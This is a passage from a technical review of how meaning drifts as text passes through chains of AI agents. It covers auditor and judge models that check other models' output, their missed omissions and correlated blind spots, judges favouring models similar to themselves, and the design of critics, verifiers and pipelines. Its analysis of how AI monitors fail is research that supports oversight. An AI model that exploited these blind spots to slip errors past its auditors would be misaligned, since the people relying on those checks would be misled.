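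The researchers also compared five models at the first stage, where the false figures still stood in plain view:

| Model | All planted errors detected | Dollar amounts | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 51.4% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 69.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 85.6% | 98.0% |

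Moving a percentage by up to 12 points often produces an odd value, while a cost figure that is 20% too high is still plausible. Singh and Pawar therefore call the ceiling structural. This is right in principle for auditors without the source. If the false value is as plausible as the true one, a better model has no additional evidence unless it remembers the real figure. Models may have remembered figures here, because the filings are public and may have been in their training data, but they could not do this with an internal report they had never seen.

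The detection rates are hard to interpret, even as a measure of auditing by plausibility, because the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the judges. An auditor that flagged every number would have scored 100%.

No language model in the study had access to the source filing, so the experiment provides little evidence about auditors that do. An auditor with the filing can check whether it contains the $71.2 billion figure, instead of judging whether that cost is believable.

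Planted numbers are also easier to detect than lost caveats, because a false number is still in the text, where an auditor can notice that it looks odd. The sentence "Watch A withstands pool water" has lost its caveat but is still plausible, consistent and even true, so an auditor without the source has no reason to flag it.

### Omissions are hard to detect even with the source

The most informative test of source-based auditing comes from medicine. Some clinics use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and a second model compares the note with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such auditors notice what the note leaves out. In three published human audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in such notes.

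The researchers corrected a set of notes against their transcripts, then made a flawed copy of each note by introducing exactly one error. In 293 pairs the flawed copy lacked a fact, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. Their first measure is how often an auditor scores the flawed copy below the corrected note, where chance is 0.5. Across eight auditor designs, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

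In practice, an auditor must judge a single text without an error-free version to compare it with. None of the eight auditor designs flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically made the auditors more or less suspicious of all notes, but didn't help them tell good notes from bad ones.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested a simpler version of the task. Models received an original text and a shortened copy side by side and had to name what was missing. Fox and colleagues report that models found insertions with F1 scores (which account for both missed items and false alarms) of 86% to 99.5%, but that scores dropped by 56.9% on average for omissions. The proposed explanation is that attention links pieces of text, and a gap leaves nothing to link to. *AbsenceBench* covers only plain deletions, so it may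 overstate how well models detect a caveat lost in paraphrase.

What helped in the medical test was to replace the open question "Is anything missing?" with a comparison from source to text, in which the auditor lists the facts in the source and looks for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues built this in two forms:

| Method | Notes with an omission detected | Perfect notes flagged | Measured cost per note |
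|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | Higher |
| List and checks within one model call | 36.9% | 6.2% | About a tenth of that |

Both methods detect omissions, but the better one still misses 63% of the affected notes. Both also fail when a fact missing from one section appears under another heading. This matters in a clinical record, because a doctor may read only one section, but it matters less for drift, since the next agent can still find the fact.

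The study's researchers had planned to use notes written by clinicians as the correct answers, but all 98 that they examined differed materially from the matching transcripts. Some stated uncertain findings as fact. In one, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. Testing an auditor against such notes would penalize it for correct judgments.

An auditor's average accuracy can also overstate how well it checks the most important claims. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had six models check 1,913 Japanese claims against preselected web sources. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary ones. Developers should therefore measure an auditor's accuracy separately on the claims that readers will act on.

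These results don't show how well auditors work on long documents. A consultation in the medical benchmark yields about 25 to 33 core facts, while a long contract may contain thousands. Listing and checking them all takes much more work, and the list may have gaps. Even on its own texts, *AbsenceBench* found that many reasoning models produced more than three times as many reasoning tokens as the document contained.

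### Do auditors share the blind spots of the agents they check?

An auditor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the writer. Many language models learn from similar data, so an auditor may fail to detect the writer's errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. On another, with 349 models, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7%.

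Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Models from different companies therefore may not make independent errors.

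Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether this affects a judge's verdicts. Their measure of similarity, called CAPA, corrects for the fact that two good models agree often simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every question has five options. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on 1%, so they would agree on 65% by chance. If they agree on 79%, κ is 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.4. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option rather than only their final choices.

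Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the better its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because models similar to a good judge tend to be good themselves, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen2.5 model judged 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

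Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They note that their results do not establish the cause of this correlation.

Both studies tested what models know, and neither judge had a reference text, so the results apply most directly to auditors without the source. An auditor with the source doesn't need to know whether a watch withstands salt water, because it can read the answer. But the medical results suggest that even this auditor can miss omissions. If an agent tends to drop caveats and auditors generally tend to overlook gaps, access to the source alone won't keep the auditor from missing the dropped caveats.

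In the financial reports, the auditors often missed the same errors. Gemini missed 95 of the 346 planted errors and DeepSeek missed 84. If their misses were independent, they would have had about 23 in common, but they had 45. Of the 45 errors that Qwen3.5 missed, Llama also missed 38, so adding Llama as a second auditor would have caught only 7 more. Shared training need not be the reason, since some false figures may have been closer to plausible values and harder for any auditor to spot, but the overlap limits the benefit of a second auditor either way.

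### A different model, a program or a person

The main reply is that developers can choose a checker that fails in different ways from the model it checks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems, from mathematics to general knowledge. One model solved the problems and another accepted or rejected the answers. The study measured the benefit as *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct.

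In an invented example, a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right. A verifier that accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones passes 54 right and 12 wrong answers. Of these, 82% are correct, a gain of 22 points over the solver alone. If the verifier shares the solver's errors and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, it passes 54 right and 24 wrong ones, and the gain falls to 9 points.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. This is compatible with the finding that strong models increasingly share errors, because a strong auditor may make fewer mistakes but share more of those with the writer. The experiments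 tested answers to problems, however, so they don't show how much using a second family helps when checking fidelity to a source.

A program can differ from a language model more fundamentally. At the first stage of the financial chain, GPT-4o missed 28% of the planted errors and the number-matching program missed 8.1%. Both missed 2.3%, the rate expected if their misses were independent. GPT-4o failed when a false value was plausible, while the program most likely failed when it couldn't match a number's format or unit, and these causes are largely unrelated. (The 2.3% also contradicts Singh and Pawar's statement that every planted error was detectable at this stage.) The result supports combining different methods, but it doesn't show that a program outperforms a model with the same information, because only the program had reference data.

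People may help most with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as other objective errors. The gap between catching added content and catching missing content therefore seems specific to model auditors. But people can still be unreliable overall, and few organisations could afford a human check at every hop.

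### How many alarms are correct

How often an auditor's flags are correct depends on its detection rate, its false alarm rate and how common faults are. Suppose 5% of the outputs from 1,000 hops are faulty. An auditor that detects 80% of these 50 faults flags 40 of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 10% of the 950 sound outputs, it flags another 95. Only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, are then correct.

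The same calculation with the two medical methods, assuming that 5% of texts have an omission, gives the following result:

| Auditor | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detection, 10% false alarms | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| Separate check for each fact | 12 | 26 | 32% | 38 |
| List and checks within one call | 18 | 59 | 24% | 32 |

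The cautious method detects far fewer faults than the first auditor, but its flags are about as likely to be correct. That likelihood also depends on how common faults are. If 30% of the outputs were faulty, 77% of the first auditor's flags would be correct.

False alarms add up along a chain. With a 10% rate at each hop, a flawless chain of ten hops has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms are independent. Requiring a second auditor to confirm each flag would reduce false alarms. If the second auditor had the same rates and erred independently, 32 correct and about 10 false flags would remain, making 77% of them correct. However, the pair would miss 18 faults instead of 10. If the two auditors tend to flag the same harmless phrases, the improvement will be smaller.

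### Veto, retry or correction

When most flags are false, what the pipeline does with them matters as much as the auditor's accuracy.

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis. A planning agent writes the success criteria before work begins, and the user approves them. Other agents then write and run code, and critics that use models from other providers check the results. Any critic can veto an output, which sends it back for another attempt. After repeated failures, the system asks the user.

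Of 522 sessions with real users, 130 produced output that passed at the first attempt. In the other 392, critics that check code and charts sent work back, and the company counts 344 of these sessions as recovered. A final critic, which compares the output with the user's intention, caught 7 of the remaining 48. Users rejected the output in the other 41 sessions, or 7.9% of the total.

These figures measure acceptance rather than accuracy. A user may accept a wrong analysis, and a critic may reject a correct one, which then counts as a recovered error. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so the true share of faulty first attempts could be well below the 75% they assume. They also note that multiplying the shares that got past each layer gives the observed rejection rate, but the two have to match because the shares were calculated from the same sessions.

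The final critic is the most relevant to drift in meaning, and it caught only 15% of the errors that reached it. Most of the recovered errors were faults in code, such as wrong logic or misused functions, where running the program gives the critic evidence. Retries used 38.6% of the credits charged for the 392 sessions, mostly in the 109 sessions that needed six or more extra attempts.

A smaller test in the same paper shows how asking an agent to check itself can introduce errors. In 6 of 10 trials, a single agent found a $40 discrepancy between invoices and recorded expenses. When asked to verify five correct answers, the model changed three to wrong ones. The full system was right in 18 of 20 trials, but it differed from the single agent in many ways besides having critics.

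A lighter intervention is to attach advice. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a steering agent reads each handoff and can pass it on unchanged, add a note for the recipient, or return it with feedback. The study concerns drift from a goal, such as when an agent keeps searching for one film after finding the actress the question requires. It measures whether the final answer is right, not whether each text stays faithful to its source.

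The steering agent first spends about 0.3 seconds estimating, from a single predicted word, whether an intervention would affect the outcome. It then spends about 30 seconds reasoning and writing its advice, but only if the estimate is high enough. The researchers trained both steps by letting the same task continue with and without an intervention and comparing the results.

The test pipeline had a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser, all small open models. The score, from 0 to 100, measures word overlap with the correct answer.

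| Condition | Average score | Agent turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained steering at every handoff | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained steering at every handoff | 47.8 | 11.9 |

Without training, the supervisor made the system worse and more than doubled the number of turns. Shen and colleagues describe a related problem with verifiers, which may keep rejecting answers that already meet the goal until a success turns into a failure. The trained supervisor raised the average score by 5.3 points over no steering, mostly on questions that require several searches. It lowered the score on two of the three sets of simpler questions.

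A fidelity auditor's training signal would have to come from the source rather than the final answer, and neither study tested that. One safeguard against false flags is to require each flag to quote the source passage that the text contradicts or omits. A program can confirm that the passage exists, and the writing agent can then restore the missing limit without guessing what the auditor objected to.

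## Do fewer rewrites and stricter instructions reduce drift?

Gates and auditors check for damage after an agent has rewritten a text. Developers can also try to prevent damage by having fewer agents rewrite the text or by giving each agent less freedom to change it.

The simplest way to reduce the number of rewrites is to cap the chain's length. How much a cap helps depends on the *loss curve*, which shows how much of the source's content remains after each hop.

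### When a cap helps

Suppose every hop retains the same share r of the content it receives. After n hops, the text retains

R(n) = rⁿ

Another chain may lose a lot at the start and then settle, because the remaining content is easy to pass on. If a share p survives indefinitely, and each hop retains a share q of the rest, then

R(n) = p + (1 − p) · qⁿ

The table compares the two curves with invented numbers (r = 0.9, p = 0.58 and q = 0.3):

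| Hops | Constant loss | Early loss, then a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 71% |
| 2 | 81% | 62% |
| 3 | 73% | 59% |
| 5 | 59% | 58% |
| 10 | 35% | 58% |

After five hops the chains look almost the same, so a developer who measures only the final text can't tell which curve applies. But shortening the chain from five hops to two preserves another 22 percentage points in the first case and only 4 in the second.

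If every hop retains the same share r of the content it receives, a chain can have at most ln T / ln r hops and still retain at least a share T of the original. If T is 80%, the limit is two hops when each retains 90% and eleven when each retains 98%.

A shorter chain usually has to do the same work, so one agent takes over the tasks of two. This larger step may lose more than either of the smaller ones. Combining two steps that each retain 90% of the content is worthwhile only if the new step retains more than 81%.

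### Loss curves in real chains

Cao and Dou's text-only chains, which passed on single unverified claims, had both early and late losses. In the same-model chains, the share of outputs equivalent to the original claim fell by 37 points over five hops, about 25 of them at the first hop. Each later hop kept, on average, about 96% of the share that remained. At that rate, stopping after three hops would have left about 68% of outputs equivalent, compared with 63% after five. Copying the claim at the first hop would have helped far more.

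Such a curve can arise when some claims survive rewriting much better than others. Suppose 30% of claims have a 20% chance of surviving each hop, while the other 70% have a 98% chance. On average, 75% survive one hop and 63% survive five, very close to the measured values. Here, a cap does little for the fragile claims, because most of them are lost at the first hop. The measure may also miss later damage, since an output that is no longer equivalent can become more distorted without changing the share.

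In Cao and Dou's mixed chain, most of the loss came at the fourth hop, so stopping after three hops would have kept 79% of outputs equivalent instead of 31%. Mistral always came fourth, so replacing it might have had a similar effect.

The most complex translation chains of Mohamed and colleagues lost almost everything early. Two or three small models, chosen at random for each step, translated news articles through several languages and back into English. The scores are the share of claims in the output that the original article supports:

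| Intermediate languages | Models | Translations per round | Score at round 10 | Score at round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, Thai | 2 | 3 | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai | 3 | 3 | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai, Chinese, German | 2 | 5 | 0.054 | 0.04 |

Capping the chain at ten rounds would have helped very little, because the rounds after that lowered the score by at most 0.035. If the score in the first row started at 1 and fell by the same proportion each round until round ten, it would have been about 0.76 after one round. The cap would therefore have to come within the first few rounds to keep most of the facts.

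The chain with four intermediate languages declined fastest per round. But it had made 50 translations by round ten, compared with 30 in each of the other two chains, so its faster decline doesn't show that each translation did more damage.

How factuality declines also depends on the task. When the same small models rephrased 30 news articles in English, factuality fell more steadily and had not clearly leveled off after 100 rounds, so a cap on the number of rewrites could have helped at almost any point in those chains.

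Before capping the number of hops, a developer should compare the text with the source after each one. If most of the loss occurs at the first hop, improving that hop helps more than removing the fifth.

### Reducing depth without dropping work

A pipeline can have many agents but few rewrites. An agent that only sorts, selects or comments on texts can forward them unchanged and attach its own contribution separately. If only two of five agents rewrite the text, and each rewrite retains 90% of the content, 81% remains at the end, compared with 59% if all five rewrite it. But the material gets longer, and the last agent has to reconcile the comments.

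A pipeline that has to combine many texts can merge them in a tree. Suppose a report has 64 parts. Sequential merging combines the first two and then adds one part at a time, which takes 63 merges. The first part goes through all 63, while the last goes through only one. A tree that merges four texts at a time reduces the 64 texts to 16, then 4, then 1. This takes 21 merges on three levels, and every part is rewritten three times. Agents can also do the merges on each level in parallel.

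If each merge retains 90% of the details in its inputs, the tree retains 73% of the details from every part. Sequential merging retains 90% of the details from the last part but about 0.1% from the first, with an average of 14% over all parts. A merge that condenses four texts into one will probably lose more than a merge that adds one part to a summary, but the tree would still retain more on average than sequential merging if each of the tree's merges kept more than 52%.

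Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, analyse these arrangements mathematically. In one version of their model, each message is a numerical estimate, and every handoff adds a random error with variance σ². If the first estimate has a mean squared error of v₀, the error after L hops in a chain is

v(L) = v₀ + L · σ²

The squared error grows linearly because the model assumes that the errors at different hops are independent and average zero. Suppose instead that every agent shifts the estimate by the same amount δ, much as the models in *From 'May' to 'Is'* repeatedly overstated certainty. Over L hops, the shifts add up to L · δ and contribute L² · δ² to the squared error. Doubling the chain's length then quadruples this part of the error, so a cap becomes more valuable.

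The arrangement with the fewest handoffs is a star, in which every agent sends its text directly to one final agent. Its size is limited by how much the final agent can read. With 64 texts of 4,000 tokens each, that agent would need room for 256,000 tokens, while an agent merging four of them in a tree needs room for 16,000. Liu and colleagues prefer a star if everything fits, and see a tree mainly as a way around the reading limit.

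A tree also has a limit of its own. If each agent averages b estimates of the same quantity, the error in a very deep tree approaches

σ² / ((b − 1)(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of agents whose estimates are merged. With b = 4 and σ² = 1, the limit is about 0.33 if the errors are independent and about 3.3 if ρ is 0.9. Adding levels cannot reduce the error below this limit, and it increases the error if the original estimates are already more accurate than that. Longer messages can help if they reduce σ².

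This averaging only works when several agents report on the same thing. If each of the 64 parts describes a different watch, no other part can correct an error about Watch A, and the tree's only advantage is that it needs fewer rewrites. Liu and colleagues tested their theory in simulations that follow its assumptions, so their formulas explain the trade-offs but don't predict how much a real text would lose.

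### One agent or several

A single agent that does all the work avoids handoffs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had a lead agent that distributed and reviewed the work. Decentralised teams exchanged messages in rounds of debate. Hybrid teams combined a lead agent with direct exchanges between agents.

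The table gives average success rates, with the change from the single agent in brackets:

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+81%) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9%) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (+6%) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (+2%) | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2%) | −15% |
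| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39%) | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and kinds of teams was −0.3%, but this average is of little use for choosing a design because results varied widely depending on how well agents could divide the work. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the material and craft the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although neither job required a separate agent.

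The planning tasks resemble a document pipeline in that each step depends on earlier ones. But none of the teams was a chain in which each agent sees only its predecessor's text, and the study measured task success rather than fidelity to a source. Liu and colleagues did not test real models. Neither study can therefore settle whether a tree preserves a document better than a chain at the same cost.

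Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of iterations in total, but they report that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. The extra computation may explain part of the teams' gains in financial analysis, and it makes their losses in planning more striking.

The paper also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the number of tokens in the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how quickly false claims multiply. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the amplification estimate didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other properties of the teams.

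Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. The software and planning results fit this threshold, but on office tasks the decentralised team still did better than the single agent, which already succeeded 62.9% of the time. If the threshold holds for newer models, a single agent will be the better choice for more tasks as models improve.

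Using a single agent means losing parallel research, specialised models for each role and an independent check. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped least when a model checked its own answers. A single agent can also still rewrite material more than once, because summarising its own work when its context fills up adds a hop. Reading everything at once can also work poorly, as it did with the books in Ou and Lapata's study.

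### How strict an instruction has to be

If a pipeline needs all its rewrites, a developer can still try to reduce the loss at each one. Mohamed and colleagues compared three translation prompts, using 30 news articles and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Prompt | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Simple | A translation from one language into the other |
| Base | A translation that preserves all the meaning and context, without an introduction or summary |
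| Constrained | The same, without adding, omitting or modifying any details, and as close as possible in tone and style |

The more constrained the prompt, the better the chain preserved both wording and facts. The paper shows this in graphs but gives no numbers for the size of the effect. Some of the improvement may come from keeping stray sentences out of the chain. The simple prompt doesn't forbid an introduction such as "Here is the translation", which would become part of the text in the next round.

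Instructing a model to preserve the meaning doesn't guarantee that it will, either. Mohamed and colleagues used the base prompt in their main experiments, including the complex chains whose scores fell below 0.08 within ten rounds.

Perez and colleagues tested a broader kind of constraint by changing the task. Over 50 generations, continuing a text erased an estimated 22 to 42 percentage points more of the initial differences between texts than rephrasing did, and taking inspiration from a text fell in between. Rephrasing largely preserved the original spread of positive and negative texts.

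These three tasks have different purposes, and a continuation isn't meant to repeat the original. Perez and colleagues therefore ran further chains that varied only in how much change the task allowed, and again found stronger attractors when the task allowed more freedom. This supports giving agents narrow tasks, such as "shorten this paragraph" instead of "write something based on this paragraph". However, they didn't measure meaning, so their results can't show how many facts a narrower task would preserve.

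### Telling agents to be accurate, inaccurate or neither

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) provides a more direct test. It reviews 576 simulations that use language models to study social behaviour, and its main concern is that researchers often give instructions that produce the behaviour they want to observe. For example, researchers in an earlier telephone-game experiment instructed agents to pass on messages "as accurately as possible".

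The researchers repeated this experiment with 20 texts and chains of 15 agents, using a version of GPT-3.5 from early 2024. They ran each text five times under each of three conditions, for 100 chains per condition. In the first condition, agents had the original instruction to be accurate. In the second, they only had to relay the message, and in the third, they had to relay it "as inaccurately as possible". They measured fidelity at every step by embedding similarity.

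Fidelity fell faster without the instruction to be accurate. The estimated difference was 0.011 (P < 0.0001). The description of the analysis suggests that this is the difference at each transmission. If so, it adds up to about 0.16 over the whole chain, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between agents without an accuracy instruction and agents instructed to be inaccurate (P = 0.079). This does not show that the two groups were equally unreliable, because the estimated difference of 0.044 has an implied 95% confidence interval from about −0.005 to 0.093, which is compatible with no difference but also with a considerable one. Embedding similarity may also miss the reversed facts and changed numbers that a deliberately inaccurate agent might introduce, and GPT-3.5 may not have followed the unusual instruction consistently.

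If agents are instructed to be accurate, that instruction is already a countermeasure, so the experiment may understate drift in a pipeline without it. The advertising agents in Huang and colleagues' study had no instruction to stay close to the report, while the translation agents did, so differences between the two studies partly reflect their prompts.

An accuracy instruction makes a simulation of human rumours less realistic, because people usually pass on stories without one, but it is a sensible part of a system for producing faithful company summaries. Tests of more elaborate measures should therefore include the instruction in every condition. If only the chain with gates has a careful prompt, researchers may credit the gates with an improvement that adding one sentence to the prompt would have achieved.

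Instructions can also conflict with the task. An agent told to omit nothing cannot reduce two pages to 25 words. In such cases, the prompt has to specify what to keep, as Lee and colleagues' improved prompt for company filings did.

Improving each rewrite can preserve as much content as removing some of them. In a five-hop chain where each hop loses the same share of content, raising retention from 90% to 95% per hop leaves 77% of the content at the end, while cutting the chain to three hops at 90% leaves 73%. The prompt experiments don't provide retention rates for ordinary documents, so a developer would have to measure whether a stricter prompt achieves such a gain.

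## Does variety among models and samples prevent convergence?

Strict instructions and short chains limit how far each text moves, but they don't remove the chains' shared tendency to drift in the same direction. If an office condenses ten thousand complaints with the same model and prompt, the summaries may still drift towards one kind of text. Adding variety, such as a higher temperature or a different model at each hop, might help, but it can take each chain further from its source even as it keeps the chains different from one another.

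### Texts that differ from each other and are both wrong

Suppose the source for Watch A gives a battery life of 15 hours and the source for Watch B gives 9 hours. The usual model pulls such figures towards 12 hours, and another model pulls them towards 18. The numbers are invented:

| How the chains work | Watch A at the end | Watch B at the end | Difference between the texts | Error for A | Error for B |
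|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model, no randomness | 12 hours | 12 hours | 0 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Usual model, much randomness | 8 hours | 17 hours | 9 hours | 7 hours | 8 hours |
| Usual model for A, other model for B | 12 hours | 18 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours | 9 hours |

In the first row, the texts have converged completely. Randomness makes them differ by more than the sources did, and using two models restores the original 6-hour difference exactly. But in both of these cases Watch B now has the longer battery life, so a buyer would choose the wrong watch.

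More generally, suppose randomness adds an independent error with mean zero and variance v to each final figure. The mean squared error of each text then rises by v, while the mean squared difference between the two texts rises by 2v. The noise therefore improves diversity scores but worsens fidelity scores.

The office needs the final texts to differ because the complaints differ. A simple test is to give a reader ten final texts and their ten sources in random order and ask the reader to match them. The reader can't do this reliably if the texts have converged or if they differ only because of noise, although a diversity score would be high in the second case.

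### Variety in series and in parallel

Variety *in series* means that successive hops in one chain use different models, or that each hop involves more randomness. Variety *in parallel* means that several agents process the same text independently and the pipeline then compares or merges their versions.

Suppose one agent changes Watch A's battery life from 15 to 12 hours. If the agents work in series, the next one sees only the 12 and has no reason to doubt it, even though it may run on a model that would never have made this mistake. The data-processing inequality applies to a chain whether its models are identical or different. If three agents instead read the source in parallel and write 15, 15 and 12, the disagreement shows that at least one is wrong.

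If each agent gets the figure wrong 10% of the time and no later agent corrects it, 27% of three-hop chains end with an error. If three agents with the same error rate instead produce versions in parallel, and their errors are independent, a majority of the versions are wrong in 2.8% of cases.

A majority vote among three agents removes most of their independent errors but none of the errors they share. If all three make the same mistake in 5% of cases, and independent mistakes raise each agent's error rate to 10%, the majority is wrong in about 5.8% of cases. Taking several samples from one model therefore helps against occasional slips but not against mistakes the model makes consistently. The versions also have to branch off before the error occurs, because three agents that all start from a text with the wrong figure will probably agree on it.

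### Higher temperature

Mohamed and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to translate 30 news articles into French and back repeatedly, at five temperatures from almost 0 to 1. At the lowest temperature, factuality fell slightly over the first two rounds and then stabilised. At a temperature of 1, it fell fastest and kept falling.

One likely reason is that a model at a temperature near zero almost always gives the same output for the same input, so once a round trip returns the text unchanged, later rounds repeat it. At higher temperatures, each round may replace a word with a less fitting one. The test covered only one small model and the language that caused the least damage. A low temperature doesn't remove a systematic bias, such as the shift towards certainty in *From 'May' to 'Is'*.

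Perez and colleagues varied the temperature of Llama3-8B in their telephone game. Higher temperatures strengthened the attractors when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued one. They suggest that randomness loosens the constraints a task sets, and that continuing a text has few constraints.

Stronger attraction here means that, in the two stricter tasks, chains run at higher temperatures preserved less of the difference between their starting texts. Their final texts were not necessarily closer together.

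Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) examined the endpoints of a loop between image and text in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. In their loop, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draws a picture from a text prompt. LLaVA, a model that can read images, describes the picture in at most 50 words, and this description becomes the next prompt. They used a search program to find 100 very different starting prompts and ran each for 100 rounds at seven LLaVA temperatures from 0.1 to 1.3, for a total of 700 runs.

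One run started with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a fragile peace deal, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. The researchers sorted the final descriptions from all runs into 12 groups of what they call "visual elevator music", including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, cities at night and palatial interiors.

Higher temperatures made consecutive descriptions differ more but had little effect on where the chain ended up. The cosine distance between consecutive descriptions settled at around 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones, while the distance from the starting prompt levelled off at about 0.85 and 0.87, respectively. The same motifs appeared at every temperature.

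The exact number of motifs is less certain. The clustering method divides any collection into groups, and the researchers chose the number beyond which more groups added little. This procedure mostly gave 15 to 20 groups for single temperatures, but 12 for all runs together. A collection can't contain fewer kinds of image than one of its parts, so the count must depend partly on the method, although the researchers interpret the lower number as a sign of overlap between temperatures. The abstract's phrase "nearly identical visuals" also overstates the similarity between groups that range from sports to village scenes. The instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may have favoured dramatic motifs.

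Some loops ran for up to 1,000 rounds. According to a Scimex news item about the study, *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, the images became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes jumped to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. Randomness can thus move a chain out of one attractor without bringing it back to its source.

### Different models at successive hops

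Mohamed and colleagues also built chains in which a random draw assigned each translation to Llama or Mistral. The table shows the average change in factuality per round for news articles:

| Intermediate language | Llama alone | Mistral alone | Both, drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 | −0.035 |

For French, the paper describes the mixed chain as worse than either model alone on all measures, although its rounded rate of factual decline only equals Mistral's. For Thai, the mixed chain's rate fell between those of the two models, much closer to Mistral's than to the midpoint of −0.028. Each round includes two translations, so Mistral makes at least one of them in three quarters of rounds, and Llama can't recover a fact that Mistral has lost. The exact ranking for Thai is uncertain, however, because the mixed chain's rate has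 a standard error of 0.019.

Adding a third model, Google's Gemma, had opposite effects in two tasks. In chains that translated through both French and Thai, it slowed the average loss slightly, from −0.036 to −0.034 per round. In chains that rephrased English articles, all three models together lost facts faster than Llama and Mistral did. Llama had declined most slowly by itself, followed by Mistral, which suggests Gemma was the weakest of the three at rephrasing. Mohamed and colleagues suspect Gemma helped with translation because it is the largest. Both results are consistent with the added model's quality mattering more than the number of different models. Cao and Dou's mixed chain can't show which matters more, because each model always had the same position in the chain.

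These experiments measured distance from the source. Perez and colleagues tested whether mixing models also changes where chains end up by combining Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B in one chain. The mixed chain's attractor often, but not always, lay between those of the two single-model chains.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why mixing models can move an attractor without removing it. Suppose one model closes a fifth of the distance to the value 0 at each hop, and another closes a fifth of the distance to 10. If they take turns, every text ends up alternating between about 4.4 and 5.6, wherever it started. The gap between two texts shrinks by 36% over each pair of hops, as it would if one model had made both hops. The mixed chain in this calculation always ends up between the two attractors, so the exceptions in the experiment suggest that real models affect each other in less regular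 ways, for example because a model treats another model's style differently from its own.

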